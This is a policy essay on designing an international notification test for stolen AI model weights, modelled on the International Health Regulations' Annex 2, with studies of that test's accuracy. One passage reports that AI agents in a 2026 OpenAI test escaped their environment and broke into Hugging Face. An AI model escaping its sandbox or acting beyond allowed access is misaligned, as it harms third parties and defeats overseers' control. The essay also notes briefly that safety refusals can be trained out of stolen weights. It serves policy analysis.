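# Deciding Which Thefts of AI Model Weights States Must Report to Each Other

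## What would a notification test for stolen AI weights have to decide?

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. They start out more or less random, and a training program adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs come close to what its developer wants. This can take months on thousands of specialised chips. The finished weights are stored as a set of files, and anyone who has the files, knows how the network fits together and has suitable hardware can run the model. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

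A theft of model weights may concern more countries than the one where it happened. If a model can help its user attack computer networks, it can do so from anywhere, and governments elsewhere can prepare only if they hear about the theft. States settled a similar problem for disease outbreaks in the International Health Regulations (2005). Annex 2 contains a decision instrument, which is a few fixed questions and a rule that turns the answers into a decision, in this case whether to notify the World Health Organization. Officials could use a similar instrument to decide whether a theft of weights is notifiable, meaning that their state must notify other states or an international body.

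### Why a stolen copy stays stolen

"Theft" is a slightly misleading word here, since the owner still has the original weights. The more accurate term is exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of its owner's systems, which leaves someone else with an exact copy.

A stolen access key lets a thief send requests to a model that stays on the provider's servers. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) relays a case from the security firm Wiz in which a thief made about 800,000 calls to Amazon's model service in 30 hours at a company's expense, until the company fixed the problem. A developer whose weights are stolen has no comparable fix, because the copy runs without any contact with the developer and there is no key to revoke or account to close. Police may seize one machine and still not know how many other copies exist.

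A thief who takes only the weights also doesn't get most of the developer's safeguards. Some of these are separate programs that screen requests and answers on the developer's servers. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an internal test in July 2026 for which OpenAI's researchers turned off the classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity. They could do so because the classifiers are not part of the model. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the weights can weaken those refusals with further training.

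The response to that July test shows how much depends on who runs a model. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), the leading closed Western models refused to help the platform's staff reconstruct the attack because their guardrails could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff instead used a Chinese open-weight model, whose developer had published the weights for anyone to download, and ran it on their own machines to analyze more than 17,000 log events. The developer had no say in this defensive use and would have had none in a malicious one.

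### What counts as a weight breach

A weight breach is any event in which weights, or material that helps to rebuild them, may have come under the control of someone unauthorised. The word "may" means the definition includes events where nobody can yet prove a loss, which are probably the majority.

The simplest form is a complete copy, which lets the thief run the model immediately. A partial copy contains some of the weight files and may be useless alone or nearly complete, depending on which files are missing and whether the thief can get or rebuild them. A third form is access without proof of copying. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) reports that researchers from Wiz broke into three companies that host AI models, Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP, and reached customers' private models and datasets. The researchers reported the flaws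 to the companies, but a malicious intruder could have had the same access, and the host might have known only that someone had been inside. The last form is exposure of training material, especially fine-tuning data, which consists of the examples, ratings and tasks that a developer uses to adapt a model after its main training.

The definition excludes two related kinds of event, unauthorised use and distillation. Techzine's *As Mythos fixes Mozilla flaws, unauthorized access spells disaster* covers a report that an unauthorised group had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to security researchers and legitimate IT organisations. Such a group can do harm, but the provider can cut off its access. In distillation, someone puts many questions to a model and trains a second model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale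 AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accuse six China-based firms of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation is worth separating from weight theft because the distiller ends up with different weights, and the evidence is a pattern of ordinary-looking requests rather than traces of an intrusion or a file transfer. The distinction is a little uncomfortable, though, since the second model may inherit much of the first one's ability.

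### The record so far

The public record of weight thefts is probably incomplete, because the victim controls the evidence and may prefer to keep quiet. GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn't tell us* describes how a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum in 2023 and learned company secrets. OpenAI told its employees but not the public, which learned of the breach from the New York Times. Nothing in that account suggests that the hacker reached any weights, but if he had, the public record would still have shown nothing until the newspaper's report.

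The breach of Fireworks AI, a US company that runs open-weight models for other businesses, is a recent case that comes close to a confirmed theft. On 6 October 2026 the company found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. In its first bulletin, as summarised by Infobae, it said it had found no evidence of access to models or training data. On 24 October intruders used a security failure at an outside cloud provider to enter the company's development machines. By 10 November, according to 林 (2026) in *警惕AI資安風險*, the company had confirmed that someone had gained unauthorised access to some customers' datasets and to incomplete model weights.

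The Fireworks case is a confirmed breach of model weights, but not a confirmed theft of a leading developer's model. Access to the weights does not establish that anyone copied them, and the published accounts do not identify the models or say how capable they were. The accounts also disagree about which intrusion exposed the weights. The Russian business outlet Инк lists weights and datasets among the data compromised in the intrusion of 24 October, while UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays Bloomberg, links "partially created" models to the earlier one. "Incomplete weights" could mean some of the files of a finished model or all the files of an unfinished one, and the second could be a working model. Some of the files may have been customers' adaptations of models that anyone can download, though that is a guess based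 on Fireworks' specialisation in open models.

### Who decides, and between what

The government applying the test would depend on a company for the facts. Arnold and Llerena give this gap in knowledge as the main reason for mandatory incident reporting within a country, where companies may be reluctant to disclose what went wrong. A foreign government faces a second gap, because it knows only what the first government passes on. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each state needs a domestic system that obliges its major companies to report serious incidents before the two states can agree on a threshold for telling each other.

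The company may itself be learning the facts second-hand. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) describes how this happened to Notion, a maker of workplace software and a Fireworks customer. Fireworks told its partners of unauthorised access on the evening of 2 November, and the developers at first thought that only synthetic test data was involved. On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer records might have leaked, and there was no confirmed list until 8 November. An official who asked on 3 November would have been told in good faith that only test data was involved, which was wrong.

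For this reason the test needs three outcomes, not just a choice between notifying and staying silent. Officials may notify when the facts meet the conditions. They may send a preliminary notice, a short early message based on incomplete facts that they later confirm, correct or withdraw. Or they may record the event and reassess it when more is known, preferably by a fixed date, because postponing the decision indefinitely amounts to deciding not to notify. The facts known on 7 October justified only recording Fireworks' breach and reassessing it later. By 10 November the facts at least arguably justified a preliminary notice, if the models were capable enough to concern other states.

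Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar two-step arrangement for domestic rules, with a simple notice first and a thorough report later, in cases where fast reporting would hinder containment of an incident. They also warn against making a report depend on several contested conditions all being met. Often nobody can establish such conditions without the information the report is meant to produce. They want model theft to be reportable even when no harm has followed. There is a fairly strong case for applying the same rule between states, because the harm from stolen weights may come months later and in a third country.

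### What states owe each other today

The most prominent arrangement between states is the one that the United States and China reached at their summit in September 2026. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet next by November, and a separate "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. (The two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".)

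The White House document does not specify which kinds of incident would trigger use of the US-China channel or which agencies will run it, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that the information to be shared and the starting date are also unclear. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent returned to the subject in a speech on 10 November, and two days later EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development, for "serious incidents" involving each country's models.

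The test would have to decide whether a weight theft counts as serious. The examples given so far describe other kinds of incident. Before the summit, Bessent had mentioned uncontrolled behaviour by AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger was an autonomous agent breaking into websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Stolen weights cause no such harm on the day of the theft, so a channel built around visible damage would miss the period in which a warning is most useful.

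The channel, as announced, also does not oblige either state to report a theft. It is a summit understanding that one side published as a fact sheet, and a state that kept quiet about a theft would break none of its stated terms. Whether some wider treaty could be stretched to cover stolen weights is a separate legal question. Even if it could, Washington and Beijing would still lack the shared threshold that Triolo thinks they have to negotiate.

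### Why fix the test in advance

A fixed test has three advantages over a vague threshold that the two governments apply case by case. It is faster, because officials do not have to argue about whether this type of event matters while a thief is already looking for hardware. It treats similar cases the same way, whether the company is large or small and whether the other state is an ally or a rival. Perhaps most important, it leaves less room for political choice. A government that notifies a rival of a theft admits that one of its leading companies has failed to guard something valuable. If each notice is a free choice, the rival will ask why it has come now and what the sender wants. Under a rule agreed beforehand, the rival can infer little more from a notice than that the conditions were met.

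Officials can still make a political choice when they answer the questions. If a question on the form is whether the model is "highly capable", an official who would rather not report the theft can find reasons to say no.

A test that relies on a capability threshold and a list of questions can be too rigid and can raise false alarms. A threshold that singles out a few models this year may cover hundreds in three years, and no list of questions will cover every new way of losing a model. Arnold and Llerena want domestic regulators to be able to revise the scope of reporting as understanding improves. States would need each other's consent to make the same revision, which would take longer. False alarms do more harm between rival states than they do domestically, because every notice reveals something about a company's defences. Triolo thinks that how long the US-China channel lasts will depend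 on how well it protects sensitive information.

States designing a notification test must decide how many false alarms they will accept, and in exchange for what. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group of states looks back on 200 weight breaches, 20 of which warranted a notice. The test sorted them as follows:

| | Notice warranted | Notice not warranted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the instrument | 16 | 18 | 34 |
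| Left out | 4 | 162 | 166 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The instrument selects 16 of the 20 events that warrant a notice, a sensitivity of 80%, and leaves out 162 of the 180 that do not, a specificity of 90%. Only 16 of the 34 events it selects warrant a notice, so its positive predictive value is 47%. This value is low because few events warrant a notice. If only 5 of the 200 did, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield about 24 notices, of which 4 would be warranted, or one in six. Serious weight thefts are likely to be a small share of all breaches, so any instrument that seldom misses one will probably produce many unwarranted notices. These are easier to accept if most are preliminary notices, which are short and which the sender can withdraw.

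The table also depends on knowing which 20 events warranted a notice. Hardly any thefts have been confirmed, so a panel of experts would have to decide this by judging worked cases, and the measured sensitivity would be only as reliable as the panel's judgments.

Reproducibility, which the table does not show, is the degree to which different assessors reach the same decision when given the same facts. Two officials who agree on 170 of the 200 events have an agreement rate of 85%, but much of that could be due to chance. If each picked 34 events at random, they would still agree on about 144, mostly on events that neither had picked. High agreement also does not make a test good. Officials told never to notify anybody would always agree, but their sensitivity would be zero.

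## How does the health regulations' test work?

Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (IHR) consists of a one-page flowchart and two pages of guidance. Before it took effect on 15 June 2007, states had to report cases of cholera, plague and yellow fever to the World Health Organization (WHO) automatically. WHO's *Notification and other reporting requirements under the IHR (2005)* explains that states now have to report any event on their territory that "may constitute a public health emergency of international concern", even if nobody yet knows what is making people ill. Such an emergency is an extraordinary event that puts people in other states at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response.

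The word "may" keeps the threshold for notifying WHO low. WHO's Director-General decides separately whether a reported event is an emergency. According to Hamblion's *IHR Operational Processes*, states reported 4,861 events between 2007 and 2022, and WHO declared seven emergencies, roughly one for every 700 events.

### Three routes into the flowchart

An official who learns of an outbreak starts with the three boxes at the top of the chart. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains their current wording.

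The box on the left lists the diseases that always require notification: smallpox, poliomyelitis from wild-type poliovirus, human influenza from a new subtype, and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). A single case is enough, and the official skips the four questions asked about other events. The stated reason is that such a case "is unusual or unexpected and may have serious public health impact". Those are two of the four criteria, and any two are enough to require notification, so states in effect applied the test in advance to diseases where they expected no argument.

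The box on the right lists cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, West Nile fever, and other diseases of special national or regional concern, such as dengue. For these the official must work through the four questions but may not have to notify anyone. These diseases are listed because they have done serious harm and spread quickly between countries in the past, though not every outbreak does.

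The middle box covers any other event of potential international concern, including one of unknown cause, and it also leads to the four questions. The event need not be infectious. The UK Health Security Agency's *International Health Regulations 2005* (2025), its protocol as Britain's National Focal Point, extends to chemical and radiological events. Without this route, states would have no duty to report a new disease until someone had added it to a list.

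Officials can also report an outbreak without first working out whether somebody caused it, for instance through a laboratory accident. An early draft of the test, PPHSN's *Proposed Draft Decision Instrument for Assessment of Public Health Emergencies* (2017), included a question about intentional or accidental release. (The date is for the copy hosted online by the Pacific Public Health Surveillance Network; the draft is older than the Regulations.) The final Annex 2 has no such question, and Article 7 covers unusual events "irrespective of origin or source".

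### The four questions

The four criteria came from a project at the Swedish Institute for Infectious Diseases, according to a training worksheet from PPHSN (2017). Each criterion has its own guidance questions, 11 in all, and a "yes" to any of a criterion's questions is enough to meet it.

| Criterion | Guidance questions |
|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | 1. Are there many cases or deaths for this place, time or population? 2. Could the impact become high? 3. Does the state need outside help to investigate or control the event? |
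| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | 4. Is it unusual? 5. Is it unexpected from a public health perspective? |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | 6. Is there a link to similar events in other states? 7. Does anything suggest that the agent, or whatever carries it, could cross a border? |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | 8. Have similar events led to restrictions before? 9. Could the source be food, water or other goods that crossed a border? 10. Is there a connection with an international gathering or a busy tourist area? 11. Have foreign officials or international media asked for more information? |

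Several of these questions come with non-binding examples. Question 2 has eight, including signs that treatment is failing, cases among health staff, and a significant risk "even if no or very few human cases have yet been identified". That last example is important because it allows officials to call an event serious before it has hurt many people.

It takes fairly little to make an event notifiable. The 11 questions form 55 possible pairs, and in 44 of them the two questions belong to different criteria, so a "yes" to both is enough. A single fact can also count toward two criteria. If an illness is spreading locally and the first patient had just been at an international tournament, the tournament is a reason to expect both international spread (question 7) and restrictions (question 10). The answer to question 11 depends on publicity, so an outbreak that foreign reporters have heard about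 can meet the criterion when an identical outbreak that the government has kept quiet does not.

### What "any two" means in practice

Under the any-two rule, which appears below the guidance questions, states that answer "yes" for any two of the four criteria "shall notify WHO". Four yes-or-no answers can combine in 16 ways. Eleven of these combinations require notification: six with two criteria met, four with three and one with all four. Of the other five, four have one "yes" and one has none. Some combinations are more common than others, so the share of events that are notifiable need not be 11 in 16.

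Officials who answer the questions in the chart's order can stop as soon as they know the outcome. The table shows every sequence of answers under the any-two rule, with a dash where an answer can no longer change the result.

| Serious | Unusual | Spread | Restrictions | Patterns covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | – | – | 4 | Notify |
| Yes | No | Yes | – | 2 | Notify |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | 1 | Notify |
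| Yes | No | No | No | 1 | Do not notify yet |
| No | Yes | Yes | – | 2 | Notify |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | 1 | Notify |
| No | Yes | No | No | 1 | Do not notify yet |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | 1 | Notify |
| No | No | Yes | No | 1 | Do not notify yet |
| No | No | No | – | 2 | Do not notify yet |

A flowchart could easily mishandle the pattern of two "no" answers followed by two "yes" answers. A mild and common stomach illness at an international tournament, for example, may be neither serious nor unusual, yet it could spread abroad and lead to restrictions. A flowchart that sent this event to "not notified" after the first two answers would break the rule.

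The printed chart has six question boxes: one on seriousness, two on unusualness, two on spread and one on restrictions. A chart that follows the any-two rule in this order needs at least six. It needs two spread boxes because officials who already have one "yes" can notify if they also answer "yes" on spread, while officials who have none must go on to the question about restrictions. If the chart excluded events that were neither serious nor unusual, it would need only one spread box. So unless the drafters included an unnecessary box, the chart and the rule agree that an event meeting only the last two criteria is notifiable. This inference is based on the boxes, not the arrows between them. A misdrawn arrow would create a conflict within Annex 2, but the sentence about any two criteria is clear.

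### Two time limits

Annex 1 of the Regulations requires each state to be able to assess all reports of urgent events within 48 hours. Article 6 then gives the state 24 hours from the assessment to notify WHO through its National Focal Point. Together they allow up to 72 hours from the moment a report reaches the national level. Local health workers must pass on what they know "immediately", but the Regulations set no limit in hours on how long a clinic can wait for test results.

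During negotiations over the 2024 amendments, several states, including India, the United States and New Zealand, proposed writing the 48-hour limit on assessments into Article 6 itself (WHO 2023). The adopted text leaves the limit in Annex 1, which sets out the capacities states must maintain. A state that takes five days over an assessment has therefore failed to maintain a capacity, which is a vaguer failure than missing a deadline.

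For the always-notify diseases, Britain counts the 24 hours from when the case is confirmed. If staff strongly suspect one of these diseases, UKHSA may discuss the case with WHO while awaiting laboratory confirmation. The health ministry has to approve each notification, so politics can influence the decision even when the criteria are clear.

### When officials know too little

An event that meets fewer than two criteria is classed as "Not notified at this stage", and officials are instructed to reassess it when more information becomes available. They have no deadline for reassessing it.

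The chart also has no box for "don't know". Article 8 partly makes up for this by letting a state consult WHO when it has too little information to complete the chart. The state can keep WHO informed, ask what health measures would be appropriate, and request help assessing the evidence. Starting a consultation does not count as a notification or an admission.

Confidentiality makes the route easier to use, because a government can ask for advice early without telling its neighbours straight away. Under Article 11, WHO generally may not share what it learns from a notification or consultation with other states until certain conditions are met, such as that the Director-General has declared an emergency, that WHO has confirmed international spread, or that control measures are unlikely to stop the disease crossing borders.

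### What the 2024 amendments changed

The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted amendments to many parts of the Regulations on 1 June 2024, but the flowchart in Annex 2 hardly changed. It has the same two disease lists and the same four questions as the version in WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* (2008). It differs in the middle box, which now mentions "clusters of cases of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause".

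The new wording only obliges officials to put such clusters through the four questions, so Scoop's commentary *The Amended International Health Regulations And INB* overstates it by describing an obligation to report them. The practical difference may be small, though. The regulations list an unknown agent as the first example of an unusual event, so a cluster of unknown cause has to meet only one more criterion to be reportable.

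The amendments also strengthened the consultation route by changing "may" to "should" in Article 8, under which states keep WHO advised of events that do not require notification. "Should" is still weaker than the "shall" of Article 6. More ambitious proposals failed, including a points system under which a score of five or more would have triggered a notice. That proposal appears in a compilation of submissions, just before a separate one from the South American trade bloc MERCOSUR, *Proposed amendments to IHR (2005)* (2022).

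The amended text took effect on 19 September 2025. It applies in 182 of 196 states, according to WHO's overview page *International Health Regulations*. The United States rejected the amendments, so the earlier wording still applies there, but the four questions and the any-two rule are the same in both versions.

### A cholera outbreak, worked through

Suppose a coastal district reports 30 cases of cholera and no deaths in a fortnight. The report reaches the health ministry at 9 a.m. on Monday, so officials have until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to assess it. Because cholera is on the right-hand list, they must go through the four questions.

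The district has about 30 cases every rainy season, its clinics have enough supplies and the usual treatment works, so the officials answer "no" on seriousness and unusualness. They also answer "no" on spread, because no patient has travelled recently and no neighbouring country has reported cases. But two neighbours banned the district's fish after a similar outbreak three years ago, so they answer "yes" to question 8. Only one criterion is met, so the officials do not notify WHO. They record the event and may tell WHO about it under Article 8.

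On Friday a neighbouring country finds cholera in two traders who had visited the district's market. The officials reassess the outbreak and change their answer on spread to "yes". The event now meets two criteria, and they have 24 hours from this new assessment to notify WHO.

A more cautious colleague could have notified on Monday. The first example under question 2 is a pathogen with a high potential to cause epidemics, which cholera is. On that reading, the outbreak was serious from the start, and the old ban on fish met a second criterion. The same reading would make almost every cholera outbreak in that district notifiable, which is close to the automatic reporting that states abandoned in 2007. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* found Annex 2 sensitive but lacking specificity, mainly because of this kind of breadth.

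### What could carry over to stolen weights

The three routes would suit weight breaches reasonably well. States could agree on a few events that always require a notice, name others that officials must at least assess, and leave a general route for kinds of theft nobody has thought of. Like the health regulations, they could also require notice regardless of the cause. Investigators can take months to establish whether an insider, a criminal group or a foreign government took a model's weights, and other states need the warning before then.

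The two time limits would work for weight thefts only if states also gave companies a domestic duty to report breaches immediately, like the duty on local health workers. Fireworks AI, for example, took more than a month after discovering the misuse of its credentials to confirm that someone had accessed incomplete weights. A 48-hour limit that starts when the government hears of a breach would not shorten the weeks in which only the company knows.

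Consultation is harder to copy because it depends on WHO, which health officials can ask in confidence about a virus they don't understand. If a US official had similar doubts about an intrusion, the only party they could ask through the new US-China channel would be Beijing. Unless states create or choose a neutral body to take such questions, the nearest substitute is probably a short preliminary notice, which reveals more than a confidential question would.

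Two of the four criteria don't transfer well to the theft of model weights. Anyone can send a file across a border in minutes, so nearly every confirmed theft would meet the criterion on international spread. Since any two criteria are enough to require notification, those thefts would need to meet only one of the other three, which is true of seven of the eight possible combinations of answers. The criterion on travel and trade restrictions has no close counterpart. A government might ban a company's products after a theft, but that would do nothing about the stolen copy.

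The four diseases that states must always report are the same in the 2024 text of the regulations as in the 2008 printing, but a list of the four most capable AI models would be out of date within months. States would therefore have to describe models by what they can do, which is much harder to check than a diagnosis.

Weight theft differs from disease most in the evidence available. A footnote to the always-notify list refers officials to WHO's case definitions, so that a doctor in one country and an official in another mean the same thing by a case of smallpox. One laboratory can test a sample, and another can repeat the test. A weight breach has no agreed case definition, and the evidence is usually the victim's own server logs, which may be incomplete. A good negative test can nearly rule out a disease, but a lack of suspicious log entries may only mean that the intruder deleted them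 or the company never kept them. Officials can also judge whether 30 cases of cholera are a lot for a district in the rainy season, but too few weight thefts are publicly known for anyone to say how many are normal.

According to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, experts and users reviewed WHO's guidance in Geneva in October 2008, and it now includes case scenarios that show how the criteria apply. These scenarios require no laboratory, and states could start writing similar ones for weight breaches now.

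## How consistently do officials apply the health test?

WHO commissioned the first evaluations of Annex 2 in 2009, two years after it took effect. Researchers have since measured its reproducibility and its accuracy, meaning how well the events officials select match the ones that matter. States would want to know both before copying the method for stolen weights.

### Ten invented events

In a WHO-funded study, *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011) tested how consistently officials apply the test. They sent short descriptions of ten invented events to 193 National Focal Points, the offices that deal with WHO for each state, and 142 (74%) replied between November 2009 and January 2010. For each event, the officials said whether it met each of the four criteria, whether the Regulations required a notice, and whether they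 personally thought the event notifiable.

Seven public health experts assessed the same ten events, and any answer that at least five of them gave became the standard. They judged five events notifiable: a SARS-like pneumonia that had killed health workers, arsenic in drinking water, failing HIV drugs, an imported case of wild polio, and a toxin in imported wheat. They judged four not notifiable, including a moderate rise in dengue, a local infection that resisted every antibiotic, and a fuel explosion. They could not agree about the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in livestock.

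Haustein and colleagues measured agreement as the share of officials who gave the most common answer. The median share across the ten events was 78%. For the six events that most officials wanted to notify, the share ranged from 76% to 91%. For the other four, the median was 55%, close to 50%, the lowest share possible on a yes-or-no question.

Even the 78% is less impressive than it looks. If 78% of officials say "yes" and the rest say "no", two officials picked at random will give the same answer about 66% of the time (0.78² + 0.22²). At 55%, they will agree about half the time, as they would if each answered by tossing a coin. How often two officials agree is more relevant to a treaty, because each state wants to know whether its partner would treat the same event as it does.

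The typical official selected four of the five events that the experts considered notifiable (the median sensitivity) and left out two of the four that the experts did not consider notifiable (the median specificity). These figures are rough because there were so few events. One different answer changes an official's specificity by 25 percentage points. On average, officials matched the experts on 6.2 of the nine events that had a clear standard, compared with 4.5 expected from guessing. Officials who used Annex 2 more often did somewhat better, as did those from richer countries, but the two factors together explained only 15% of the variation.

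The polio case suggests the best result that states can expect, because polio is on the always-notify list and officials only had to know the list. No event had more than 91% agreement, so at least 9% of respondents did not say that polio required a notice. Asking about all four criteria even for polio may have misled some of them. Still, states that draw up an always-notify list for AI models should expect some officials to misapply it.

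### Which questions divided the officials

Excluding the polio case, the officials had to make 36 judgments, four for each of nine events. More than 70% of the officials gave the same answer on 24 of these. On ten others, fewer than 60% gave the most common answer, and five of those concerned the risk of international spread.

Haustein and colleagues trace this partly to the text of Annex 2. A virus like the one that causes SARS could clearly spread around the world, so an official who considers the virus itself will answer "yes". The examples in Annex 2 put more weight on the circumstances of the outbreak and suggest that only an imminent risk counts, so an official who follows them may answer "no". Asking whether a theft of weights is "dangerous" would be ambiguous in the same way. Some officials would judge what the model can do and others what the thief seems likely to do with it, so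 the drafters would have to specify which they mean.

The officials also disagreed about whether the rise in dengue was serious, because Annex 2 does not say how large an increase has to be to qualify. With foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people, it was unclear how the criteria apply to animals.

Most officials considered the antibiotic-resistant infection serious, so their decision depended on whether it was "unusual or unexpected". Resistance had been growing for years, which made the infection easy to foresee, but bacteria that resisted every drug were still rare. The first confirmed theft of a leading AI model's weights would raise the same difficulty, because it would be unprecedented but would surprise few security specialists. The question about travel and trade restrictions was hard because officials had to predict how other governments would react, which can depend heavily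 on politics.

Agreement was high when the facts needed little interpretation. Hardly anyone disputed that heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water is serious, or that burns from an explosion will not spread abroad. Experts still disagreed on the harder questions, and the panel had no clear majority on nine of the 36 judgments.

### Officials who broke the any-two rule

Officials broke the any-two rule in 15% of their assessments, and 64% of them broke it at least once, although it should be the easiest part of Annex 2 to apply because they only have to count their own answers. All seven experts followed it throughout. The officials found at least two criteria met in 71% of assessments, called 66% of the events notifiable under the Regulations, and considered 62% notifiable in their personal judgment. Leaving aside "don't know" answers, these figures imply that officials failed to call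 an event notifiable when the rule required it in roughly 10% of assessments, and called one notifiable when the rule did not require it in roughly 5%.

Breaking the rule made the officials' decisions more accurate. If they had applied it strictly to their own answers, they would have raised more false alarms, with median specificity falling from two in four to one in four, without a significant gain in sensitivity. They seem to have answered "yes" too readily on individual criteria and then corrected for it in the final decision, so the questions were probably a bigger source of error than the officials' disregard for the rule.

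### 175 real outbreaks

Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues studied accuracy on a much larger set of events in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2012). They worked through an existing list of 335 emerging diseases recorded between 1940 and 2004, starting with the most recent and stopping when they had enough, which gave them 175 usable events. One investigator applied Annex 2 to each event, following the any-two rule strictly and using only information available at the time.

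Three experts who did not know the investigator's decisions then rated how each event had turned out: whether it had been serious, been unusual, spread internationally, or led to restrictions. An event counted as being of international concern if their combined ratings were positive on at least two of these four points.

| | Of international concern | Not of international concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
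| Selected by Annex 2 | 44 | 80 | 124 |
| Left out | 2 | 49 | 51 |
| Total | 46 | 129 | 175 |

The instrument selected 44 of the 46 events that mattered (a sensitivity of 95.6%) and left out 49 of the 129 that did not (a specificity of 38%). Its positive predictive value was about 36%, so roughly two in three notices would have been unnecessary. It was much better at ruling events out, since only two of the 51 it left out mattered.

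The investigator and the experts reached the same verdict on 93 events, or 53%. An official who never notified anyone would have agreed with the experts more often, on 74% of events, but would have missed every event the experts thought required notification.

Accuracy also varied widely between the four criteria. The investigator's answer matched the experts' later verdict 49.7% of the time on seriousness, 58.3% on unusualness, 81.1% on spread and 96% on travel and trade restrictions. The figure for seriousness is about what guessing would achieve. The figure for restrictions may be high partly because restrictions are rare, so an assessor who nearly always answers "no" will nearly always be right. The conference abstract *Public Health Events' Assessment Per Annex-2 Decision- Instrument of the Ihr (2005)* (2023) gives some support for this. Of the events it covers, which were connected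 with WHO's European Region between 2007 and 2022, only about 16% carried a risk of interference with travel or trade, while 88% qualified as unusual or unexpected and 66% as serious.

The question on spread divided Haustein's officials but was among the easier ones for Edelstein's investigator. These findings are compatible, because one person who reads a question the same way each time can predict well even if a hundred officials would read it differently and disagree. A study with one assessor cannot measure that disagreement. Edelstein's sensitivity and specificity figures show how Annex 2 performed when one strict assessor applied it, and the results in any given country may be quite different.

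Judging the instrument by hindsight probably makes it look worse than it is. Under the Regulations, the test is whether an event *may* become an emergency, but the experts judged whether it did. An outbreak that doctors contained in a week, perhaps because someone warned them early, would count as a false alarm. Some of the 80 notices judged unnecessary were probably reasonable warnings.

Other features of the study's design may have made the test look better than it is. The investigator could recognise famous outbreaks, such as the emergence of Nipah virus, from the case material. The experts also rated events using the same four criteria as Annex 2, so the study could not reveal events that mattered for other reasons. A panel judging a test for stolen weights should ideally decide which thefts mattered without using the test's own questions.

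Two smaller evaluations put specificity at 50% (Haustein) and 55% (an unpublished 2006 WHO workshop that used ten events). All three evaluations point to high sensitivity but a specificity of little more than half at best.

### When few of the assessed events matter

About 26% of Edelstein's events were of international concern. An office that assesses every report it receives would probably find a much smaller share. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 events (5%) are of international concern. The instrument would select 48 of those 50, but also 589 (62%) of the other 950. Only 48 of the 637 resulting notices, or about 7.5%, would be warranted.

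The general formula for the share of warranted notices is

*s·p* / (*s·p* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)),

where *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the share of assessed events that matter. The table applies it with Edelstein's figures.

| Share of events that matter | Notices per 1,000 events | Warranted notices | Share warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.3% (as in the study) | 709 | 252 | 36% |
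| 10% | 654 | 96 | 15% |
| 5% | 637 | 48 | 7.5% |
| 1% | 624 | 10 | 1.5% |

The number of notices hardly changes from row to row, because most of them concern events that are not serious. At a 5% base rate, raising sensitivity until the test caught all 50 serious events would increase the share of warranted notices only from 7.5% to 7.8%. Raising specificity from 38% to 90% would increase the share to about a third, and specificity would have to reach roughly 95% for half of the notices to be warranted.

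These estimates are pessimistic because they assume that specificity stays at 38% as serious events become rarer. In a real office, many of the additional events would be obviously harmless, and officials would never put them through the four questions. Edelstein and colleagues likewise think their own positive predictive value may be too low, because their investigator assessed every event on the list.

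### How many false alarms are tolerable

Haustein and Edelstein and their colleagues agree that low specificity is not a major concern as long as there are few notifications. Edelstein's team add that missing a serious event would do more harm than the extra notices. At a base rate of 5%, the instrument produces about 12 unnecessary notices for each warranted one, which is worthwhile if missing one serious event does more harm than 12 unnecessary notices.

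WHO employs staff to sort through incoming information about outbreaks, and they discard most of it. In an average month they detect about 1,000 relevant signals, which lead to 35 new events and five rapid risk assessments, according to slides from WHO (2023). States contribute fairly little to this workload. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* counts 24 events that the United States had reported and WHO had posted on its secure website by December 2011, more than four years after the Regulations took effect.

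However, WHO may receive few notices partly because states fail to report. In its Eastern Mediterranean region, National Focal Points had notified only seven of the 37 events that WHO recorded between late 2022 and September 2023. If every state applied Annex 2 faithfully, WHO would receive more notices, including more unnecessary ones. Edelstein and colleagues warn that low specificity could then become a problem.

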